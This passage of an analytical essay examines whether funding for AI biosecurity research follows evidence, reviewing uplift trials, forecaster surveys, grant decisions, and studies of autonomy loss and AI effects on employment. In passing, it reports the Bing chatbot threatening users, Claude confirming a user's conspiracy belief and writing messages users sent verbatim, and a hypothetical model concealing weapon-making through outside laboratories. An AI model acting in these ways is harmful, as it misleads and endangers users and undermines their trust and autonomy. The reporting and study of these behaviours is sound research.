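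None of the plans would have worked. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable, and the best plan had two. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect plan would leave very difficult laboratory work to do. However, an experienced virologist might spot and correct four errors that would defeat a beginner, and the trial did not test this.

The groups were small enough for chance to shift the averages substantially. Ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made an average of 6.6 fatal errors. In a previous trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, though having four days instead of three to use their 16 hours may have helped them. Since a newer model can appear worse by a whole error, these results are weak evidence for the exact ranking of the models.

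Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily reliant on the model's help. The exercise had no comparison group working without AI, so it could reveal a dangerous plan but not measure how much the model had helped. Anthropic is testing its own product in all these cases, but it is hard to say which result would suit the company, because an alarming one means expensive safeguards but also advertises a powerful model.

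Anthropic's later published tests rely more on expert judgement than on controlled comparisons. Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported ratings by experts who had probed the model for dangerous abilities. The biologists among them gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. None of the experts gave it a 4, which would have meant it matched a world-leading specialist.

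The same document describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates were each paired with a skilled AI user to find ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from that of the general biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That suggests AI can replace some specialist knowledge. But like the 2023 classroom exercise, this one had no comparison group working without AI.

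Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that are not the most advanced of their time, because the results would probably not change its assessment. It already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies safeguards on that assumption. This value-of-information reasoning applies less well to the most advanced models, and reviewers at MCNAIR have urged Anthropic to do more tests with human participants.

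### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The figures below are their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

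| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected the novices to do better than they did and AI to help them more. The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but their median predictions imply that AI would raise success by only about a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI. With groups this small, the differences between them could also be due to chance.

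The trial's result contradicted most of the forecasts, including those of many specialists whose concerns had helped make the subject prominent. This is useful evidence against a loop in which funded studies simply confirm what their field already believes.

Three months later, after seeing the results and each other's forecasts, 65 of the 77 again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This is a small change after such a large surprise, but the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker need not be a novice.

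The forecasters also estimated how a positive result would change their views. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, against 5% of people without it. That is a larger change than the null result produced. The difference isn't necessarily bias, because an unlikely result should change beliefs more than an expected one, and the forecasters' median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that only 7% of people with AI would succeed. Even so, a few trials with mixed results could leave people more worried than they were at the start.

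An earlier survey by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters a similar question. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The group in the later survey lowered its estimate by a third after a laboratory trial. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but benchmarks may have raised concern more than trials have reduced it.

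### What the money bought

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. That is about $12,000 per participant. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A large trial can therefore cost less than a benchmark. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models during the trial.

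A benchmark produces far more results for the money than a controlled trial, because a company can rerun it on each new model. But the best-known biology benchmarks no longer provide much reassurance. When models scored below experts, their low scores helped to rule out danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was scoring 0.58 on the virology test, where experts averaged 0.22. If every strong model now passes, a company learns very little from another pass about how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

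This is the closest biology research comes to the self-reinforcing pattern that critics describe, in which a cheap test returns an alarming result every time. But companies do drop tests that stop being useful, which they would not do if the process were purely self-reinforcing. Anthropic has dropped several that its models had mastered, and it plans to drop one on designing DNA because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

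The trial's funders do not fit the simplest version of the argument either. They were the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board. Active Site consulted the funders about the design but kept control of it. This design was a risk for any funder that wanted only alarming results. In this category, at least, funded research has produced evidence on both sides.

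The evidence is much more one-sided in the people it covers, because the strongest studies tested novices. People with some training may be the greater worry. They need less help to become dangerous, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may also gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial also found larger gains among participants with more training, but the difference was not statistically significant. As of mid-2026, there appeared to be no published controlled trial of whether AI helps experts with laboratory work, since Anthropic's trial with biologists tested only written plans.

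METR gives practical reasons for this gap. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define in new research than in established procedures, and the research needs closer oversight because it could be misused. These difficulties don't suggest that the question matters less. Researchers answered the easier question about biological misuse first, even though the subject has had years of money and attention.

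## What was funded after each result

If evidence attracts funding, funders should cite alarming results when they spend more. They should also respond to reassuring results, unless only alarming results affect funding. The table lists nine decisions about AI and biology since 2023, with the evidence that was public at the time.

| Date | Decision | Size | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists start the AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, for all AI safety | No controlled trial |
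| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | – | Null trials from 2024, alarming benchmark scores |
| June 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio announce the laboratory trial of novices | $1.9 million | As above |
| November 2025 | OpenAI leads an investment in Red Queen Bio | $15 million | As above |
| February 2026 | The European Commission picks a consortium to monitor biological and similar threats | – | As above |
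| April 2026 | Coefficient Giving invites biosecurity proposals | Over $100 million expected in 2026, for all biosecurity | Null laboratory trial, alarming trial at a computer |
| September 2026 | The Hewlett Foundation funds a trial of laboratory protocols | $3.4 million | As above |
| September 2026 | Active Site starts a second trial of novices | – | As above |
| October 2026 | The UK government launches the AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in company support | As above |

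Only the first of the nine funding decisions came before any controlled trial. The other eight came after both alarming and reassuring results were available, so their timing doesn't show which results the funders acted on. The funders' stated reasons help, but an organisation announcing funding has little reason to mention findings that weaken the case for it.

### Biosecurity money before chatbots

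Funders were paying for biosecurity long before chatbots could answer questions about viruses. After the anthrax letters of 2001, one US research institute spent an average of about $1.6 billion a year on biodefence. Philanthropists were also funding biosecurity by 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million.

Some of the people who now test AI came from this earlier work. Active Site's executive director worked on antivirals and on defences against mirror organisms before focusing on AI, according to *Active Site*, a project description from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. One of Active Site's co-founders had worked on vaccines.

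Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still gives priority to work that would be worth doing even if chatbots did not exist. The first category in its *Request for Proposals* (2026) is protective masks, air filters and disinfectants, which would help against any airborne epidemic. This supports the view that interest came before the evidence. But Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, after giving "hundreds of millions" in total over all previous years, so its annual spending has probably risen. The programme exists because of the earlier interest, which does not by itself explain the growth. Coefficient Giving's explanation is that it needs to keep pace with accelerating risks from AI and biotechnology.

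### Decisions before the laboratory result

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the fund to expand research on AI safety and security in general. Biology later became one of its subjects. In its *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, the fund suggested benchmarks and uplift studies on questions such as whether a model could conceal the making of a weapon by dealing with outside laboratories on someone's behalf.

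The fund also paid for two benchmarks, which the Frontier Model Forum described in *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions include photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Both projects finished in 2025, more than a year after the first large controlled trials had found no significant benefit from AI. Those null results do not seem to have deterred the fund.

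The best models then outscored nearly all the virologists who took the virology benchmark. In the same June 2025 post, the forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio were funding the laboratory trial of novices. Of the decisions in the table, this one looks most like evidence attracting funding, because a funder paid for a cheap test, the result was alarming, and the funder paid for a larger study of the same danger.

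Two details weaken that interpretation. The forum said only that it wanted to find out whether AI helps non-experts do expert-level work, and did not mention the benchmark scores as a reason for the trial. The team of four had also probably begun preparing before those scores appeared in spring 2025, because they spent more than a year on the trial and its results came out in February 2026.

The forum also said that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. Such reviewers would be more likely to withhold a finding that AI makes it easy to build a virus than a finding that it doesn't. The loop depends on alarming evidence reaching the people who control budgets, so this rule weakened it slightly, unless the reviewers privately shared the withheld findings with funders.

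Anthropic's May 2025 decision did follow from inconclusive tests of its model, but the decision protected a product and did not fund more research.

In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, its second major biosecurity investment in less than a month, according to *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025). Red Queen Bio plans to use AI and laboratory testing to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and to design countermeasures. The reason on record is co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi's statement that biological capabilities were advancing faster than the founders had anticipated. The laboratory trial had ended by then, but its results were not yet public. Unlike a grant, the investment gives OpenAI a financial interest in a company whose market depends on people taking the danger seriously.

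OpenAI has also made smaller grants, including one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, for sharing information about AI threats across borders. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants and committed a total of $1 million to them, about $70,000 each on average, plus credits for using its models. An official at the Nuclear Threat Initiative said the worry was that sophisticated groups would become able to do even more, which a trial of novices could neither confirm nor rule out.

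On 3 February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats to help put the EU's AI Act into practice. SecureBio belongs to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. A legal duty to monitor a danger can keep tests funded whatever they find, because officials need the tests until the law changes. A risk category could therefore stay funded for years without any new evidence.

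SecureBio's history is the clearest sign of path dependence in these decisions. It employed two authors of the 2023 classroom exercise and received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. It then built the virology benchmark with money from the AI Safety Fund, and has since won testing contracts from the US government and the European Commission. The consortium also includes Nemesys Insights, which wrote the bacterial prompts, and GovAI, which published the policy paper that 1a3orn audited. Early grants probably helped these groups win later contracts, as early-career grants helped Dutch scientists. But few organisations can write good tests about dangerous pathogens, so a government that wanted them in 2026 had few groups to choose from. An advantage for particular groups also does not show that biology as a whole received more money than it otherwise would have.

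### Decisions after the null result

On 1 April, less than two months after the laboratory trial's null result came out, Coefficient Giving invited new proposals for biosecurity projects. One reason given in the announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026), was that AI could make it easier for people to pursue new biological weapons.

Coefficient Giving cited trials of novices, which it called "recent studies", as a model for what it wanted next. Its top priorities for work on AI and biology were safeguards that can detect or deter misuse and evaluations credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". Its example of such an evaluation was a "rule-in" evaluation of whether AI can help experts with novel pathogens. A rule-in evaluation is a test that could establish that a danger exists.

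A rule-in test can increase concern about a risk but is not meant to reduce it, so if the experts do no better with AI, the funder learns only that this test found no added risk. Critics of the loop could reasonably object to funding studies that can only strengthen the case for concern. But it may be honest to describe the tests as one-sided, since a negative result can mean that the participants used the model badly, as Barnett and Thiergart argued about evaluations in general. The lack of evidence about experts was also the obvious gap in the published trials, and a funder seeking valuable information would study them next after a mild result for novices.

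The Hewlett Foundation, which did not fund the first laboratory trial, also paid for a study of a new question. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), the University of Virginia will recruit about 150 students with some biological training and have them write or correct laboratory protocols, using either a leading AI model or a web search. Professionals at a company called Signature Science will then test the protocols without knowing which group wrote them. This design separates the quality of the advice from the laboratory skill of the person following it, which the first trial could not do.

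Stephen Turner, who leads the project, says that companies, governments and funders rely largely on benchmark scores, and he wants to know how well those scores predict what a person can do with a model. That question became pressing because the benchmarks and the laboratory trial had disagreed. Here, a null result seems to have attracted funding by exposing that disagreement rather than by keeping the danger in the news.

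The British government's funding decision is by far the largest to name AI as its subject, and the trials seem to have had little influence on it. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that AI speeds up medical research but also creates new biological risks and could lower barriers to harmful activity. It cites no uplift study on either side. The new laboratory will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, so most of its first work would also be useful in a natural outbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits for using their models, access and technical help instead of cash. The public money alone is more than fifty times what the laboratory trial cost.

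The largest sums in the table fit poorly with the argument about self-reinforcing attention. They went mainly to defences, and the funders justified them by pointing to general advances in AI. If the funders would have spent the money whatever the trials found, the trials did not cause the spending. The trials could still have influenced funding indirectly. The idea that AI lowers barriers to biological harm sounds obvious to a British official in 2026 partly because people have been publishing tests and warnings about it since 2023.

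There is also a case for funding defences before the evidence arrives. In August 2026, RAND published a report proposing nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that AI's abilities in biology are advancing quickly but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Two weeks later, in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) called for layers of defence before those abilities become undeniable. If a defence takes three years to build, funders need to consider the danger three years from now, and a trial of last year's models gives them little evidence about it.

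Hardly any result could count against this reasoning, because under it a null result means there is still time to prepare and an alarming one means time has run out. The same reasoning could support preparing early for structural risks, where institutions also take years to change.

### A trial every six months

The laboratory trial is the most telling case, because the people behind it proposed more trials after it found no significant effect. In a personal post for METR, one of the trial's senior authors proposed running such trials perhaps twice a year at first, and more often later. Active Site promised to repeat and refine the method, invited funders to collaborate, and suggested extending it to doctoral students, chemical synthesis and specialised biological software.

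A careful trial takes months, but a company has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. The METR post therefore proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each new model, while a separate series of trials checks every six months whether people are still interpreting the benchmarks correctly. Companies would tighten their safeguards if a trial gave a bad result. This works only if they can still do so after release, so it would not cover open models.

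Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million, less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on biosecurity in 2026. Much of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra model in the same trial would be relatively cheap. The post suggests that AI companies could pool the money, or that government institutes could run the trials.

A sceptic would see this as a loop that no result can stop. The null result led to calls for more trials, as an alarming one would have. Some of the people who interpret the results also benefit from the next grant. The METR post advertises Active Site's vacancies, and Active Site was looking for funders. Other specialists quickly gave reasons not to be reassured. Rodriguez and colleagues attributed the null result to mistakes that newer models no longer make, and Jia and colleagues warned biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers'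 lack of laboratory experience.

Even suggestions for moving on tend to stay within the same risk category. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes Rodriguez and colleagues as saying that if practical skill turns out to be an insurmountable barrier for novices, they would pay more attention to laboratory insiders and to AI agents that misuse contract research companies or automated laboratories. These priorities are sensible for a biosecurity group, but such a group will rarely conclude that the next grant should go to someone who studies labour markets, so only funders who cover several risks can make that comparison.

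The other reading is that repeating the trial is sound practice because the models keep changing. Companies released four leading models while the first trial was running, and a trial of 2025 models cannot show what 2026 models do. People repeat inflation surveys and water tests for the same reason, even when the last result was normal. The first trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which will make later trials more useful. The METR post gives the example of a later trial finding an increase of 15 percentage points, which would now be easier to interpret.

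That reading justifies repeating the trial, though not necessarily every six months. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters who had seen the null result to predict the results of future repeats. The median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, an increase of one percentage point a year, or half a point between six-monthly trials. A trial with about 150 people could not detect such a small change.

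By a rough calculation, researchers would need 600 to 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the first trial's low starting rate. That means four or five trials of the original size, which at two a year would take more than two years and cost $8 million to $10 million. The models would have changed several times by then, so the combined result would not describe any particular model. Rapid change is the best reason to repeat the trial, but it also prevents researchers from combining small trials into a firm answer. A series of inconclusive results could then support requests for further trials for as long as funders were willing to pay.

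Still, the forecasters may be wrong to expect slow progress. They greatly overestimated the AI group's performance in the first trial, so their predictions in this area deserve limited trust. Parry and colleagues also point out that AI has exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. A repeat would mainly be useful for detecting a large jump, which Hong and colleagues designed the original trial to do.

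Later events fit neither reading perfectly. Active Site's next trial of novices was due to run from 24 September to 20 November 2026, according to *Research Protocol Technician*, its job advert for participants. That is fifteen months after the first trial began, so the field has not kept close to a six-month schedule. The advert offered $26.25 an hour plus a bonus and described much the same tasks, with each participant working alongside about 40 others. If funders had been giving generously regardless of results, one would expect a faster repeat, though METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money.

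Active Site is also looking for ways to run fewer physical trials. In its MATS project description, it proposes using records from its participants to build a simulated laboratory, where researchers could quickly test each new model and decide which questions need a real experiment. This could save money by reserving trials for cases where the answer is uncertain. But as happened with the benchmarks, a cheap test could also produce frequent results that people trust more than they should.

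### Which result would lead a funder to spend less?

A funder could distinguish between the two readings by saying beforehand which result would lead it to spend less. For example, it might announce that if a trial large enough to detect a doubling finds no benefit from the newest models, it will fund no more trials of novices for two years. It could make an exception if a new model does much better on an agreed test. A funder that kept such a promise would be acting on evidence, but its spending would look more like part of a self-reinforcing loop if it broke the promise or refused to make one.

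The public reasons for these decisions contain nothing like this. Coefficient Giving wants evaluations that prompt action if they trigger, and the METR post urges companies to decide in advance which results would require safeguards, but both are thresholds for doing more. The METR post also argues that people should spend less time proving that today's AI is safe and more time working out how to tell if tomorrow's is dangerous. That may be wise, since missing a real danger would do far more harm than running an unnecessary trial. But a rule that can only add spending will let a category grow even if every study is honest and well designed.

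Parry and colleagues have shown that people can commit in advance to how a result would change their views. The survey asked forecasters, before they knew the first trial's result, how different outcomes would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. After learning the result, the 15 people who had predicted it most accurately lowered their median estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. A funder could similarly state in advance how different results would change its budget.

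None of the nine decisions cut funding or moved money from biology to another kind of AI risk. The only closure connected with this chain was that of the Meridian Institute, which originally managed the AI Safety Fund, and it had no apparent link to any finding. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over management of the fund. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named new recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals.

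Coefficient Giving has changed its priorities within biosecurity. It now says it is much less likely to fund rapid diagnostic tests, several methods of detecting outbreaks, and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, although it has supported an organisation that develops such lamps. It gave no reason for these choices. A reassuring trial of chatbots would hardly explain them, since all of these technologies could help in an ordinary epidemic.

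The lack of cuts in this list is weak evidence that funders never make them, because organisations announce new grants but seldom announce that they have declined to renew old ones. A funder could have rejected proposals for chatbot trials after February 2026 without any public record. Yearly totals for spending on AI and biology, or a list of rejected proposals with reasons, would show whether the null result affected funding.

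### Abilities that grew without biosecurity grants

The simplest alternative to a loop is that funders spent more because AI became better at biology. Benchmarks are a poor way to check this, because biosecurity funders paid for some of them. Other evidence would exist without those funders. In August 2026, Owens reports, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Scientists have also used AI to create new viruses, which prompted Guerra's article. Even without uplift studies, there was good reason to think AI was more capable in biology in 2026 than in 2023.

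These advances make it more believable that the funders of 2026 were responding to something real when they spoke of accelerating progress, and not just to the papers that earlier grants had produced. The advances do not show how much the danger grew, because the same protein designs could speed up treatments and a skilled laboratory still has to carry them out.

But more capable AI models explain a rise in spending on AI risk more easily than they explain how that spending is divided between categories. A model that can do more of a biologist's work can also do more of an accountant's or a civil servant's, so the same progress should also increase concern about structural risk. A funder who increases only the biology budget needs another reason, such as greater possible harm, more useful studies or an older commitment to the subject.

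## Evidence that exists on structural risk

There is a fair amount of evidence on structural risk from AI, even though the category has little funding. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from economists, psychologists and statisticians using methods they already had.

### Policy that waits for evidence

The best argument that neglected risks stay invisible is Casper and colleagues' response to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Politicians, investors and academics had made these calls, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, used similar language when he vetoed an AI safety bill. Casper and colleagues argued that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will keep neglecting the same problems.

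Part of the bias arises because some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can usually spot a language model making hostile statements about a group of people, and can train it to stop. But models trained this way still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to notice. Anyone who counted only the hostile statements would think the problem had gone away. Most effects of AI on society are even harder to study, because researchers cannot reproduce them in a laboratory.

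Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. A funder who requires evidence before supporting research may be asking for evidence that only the research could produce.

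Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report the results, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Without process rules, companies have a reason not to look for dangers, since lawyers advise against writing down anything that might later be used in court.

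Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring how people use a model after its release. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom only one.

The measures are meant to be neutral between risks, but most require a single developer to document a single system. This documentation would reveal far more about whether a model can help someone make a weapon than about what happens when five companies race each other or when millions of people stop doing a kind of work. Reports on how people use released models are the main exception.

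*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, called for strong evidence of a risk before governments commit heavily to a policy against it. Casper and colleagues criticized its proposals as too vague to act on, and pointed out that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

In July 2025, all seventeen authors and three others set out their position more fully and this time listed their company ties. They accepted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to delay action, and argued that governments should help produce evidence faster instead of waiting for it. They wanted large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, governments to monitor harm after release, and outside researchers to have legal protection. Most of this overlaps with the fifteen measures.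 The remaining disagreement is mainly about costly restrictions. Advocates of evidence-based policy want to match these to the strength of the evidence because a rule adopted too early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, an argument that Casper and colleagues partly accept.

These advocates classed scams, privacy violations and several other harms as ones AI already causes. They put large-scale effects on jobs among the risks with only partial evidence, together with AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. So after years of dedicated biosecurity funding, biological attacks ranked no higher for evidence than job effects, a structural risk to which AI risk funders seem to have given much less attention. The grouping is coarse, though, and the amount of evidence can still differ a great deal between two risks in the same group.

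### Looking for lost autonomy in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of personal autonomy in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two at the University of Toronto. The team used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to rate each conversation for three dangers: that the user might come to believe something false, hand a moral judgement over to the chatbot, or let it make a decision or write a message that should have reflected the user's own values.

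The ratings measure potential harm, because the researchers usually could not see what people believed or did afterwards. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, and in others it wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word. Some of the harm was real, since a few people came back to say they regretted sending such messages.

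Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 conversations a day on a service with 100 million. But like the 2023 classroom exercise on pandemics, the study has no comparison with what happens without AI. People also hear from friends that their former partners are toxic, and find conspiracy theories confirmed on websites. The ratings show that these conversations happen, but not that chatbots have made people less autonomous.

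Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, though one possibility is that the mix of people giving feedback changed. Users gave conversations with this potential for harm a thumbs-up more often than average.

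The thumbs-up finding is the closest the study comes to structural risk in the strict sense. Developers often train their models on people's preferences, and a company whose chatbot told users to think for themselves might please them less than a competitor's would. The harm would then come partly from companies' incentives, and one company behaving better would not remove it. The study did not test whether companies respond to these incentives.

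Sharma and colleagues wanted in principle to measure every form of disempowerment, but chose an individual form that was "tractable to investigate". Privacy restrictions limited them to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person over months or an institution over years. They connect their results to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. They argue that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts the values they act on, important work could drift away from what people want, but the conversations do not test this. The preference for measurable questions that critics see in the choice between risk categories also operates within structural risk.

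Other researchers have tested reliance on AI with experiments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in mathematics practice, but after losing access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI.

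The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. The report also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people.

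The experiment with students is an uplift study in reverse, because it tests whether people become worse at a task after using AI. Researchers can therefore measure some parts of structural risk quite well, at least when the harm falls on individuals and a school examination or psychological test can detect it. These measurements don't establish whether effects on individuals add up to a change in how a society governs itself, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues describe as highly speculative.

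### What employment records show

Employers keep payroll records whether or not anyone is worried about AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

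Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% gap compares the two (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), so nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than from lost jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The shortfall hardly shows in total employment because young workers are a small part of the workforce. If they held one in ten of the exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment in those jobs by only about 2%.

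Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. It shrinks when they account for the level of education in each occupation, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the ADP records overrepresent large firms and AI-exposed jobs. Other findings are more consistent with AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

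A French study found a similar pattern in hiring, but not in the total number of jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France post, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

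Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. If so, the effects of AI would be hard to separate from those of remote work. In the American data, the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work.

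Canadian evidence points less clearly to AI. Total employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not, although it generally grew more slowly for younger and less educated employees. The Institut du Québec (2026) attributes flat employment in vulnerable occupations to the rapid rise in interest rates and, more recently, to trade tensions. It notes that these occupations also suffered more during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Most of them require relatively few qualifications, so they may not be the jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues count as exposed.

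In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite Bank of Korea research showing that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The Bank of Korea could not isolate the effect of AI.

These studies disagree about whether young people have lost jobs or only found fewer openings, and about how much of this is due to AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because firms' use of AI is still modest and too little time has passed. The studies still count as evidence despite their disagreement, as does the laboratory trial of novices, which also left a wide range of answers open.

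The labour studies did not depend on AI risk grants, but they still needed funding. The payroll records would exist anyway, but someone had to pay economists to analyse them and to link each occupation to a measure of its exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took one of their measures from Anthropic, which publishes data on the tasks that people bring to Claude. Labour economics has also had large datasets and trained specialists for decades. The studies therefore contradict the claim that evidence depends on AI risk grants, but they are consistent with the broader idea that evidence appears where earlier work has already produced the tools for gathering it.

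Payroll data also don't cover the most serious structural worry about jobs, which is that governments and companies might stop listening to people whose work they no longer need. Studying that loss of political influence would require quite different data.

### Racing, concentration and escalation

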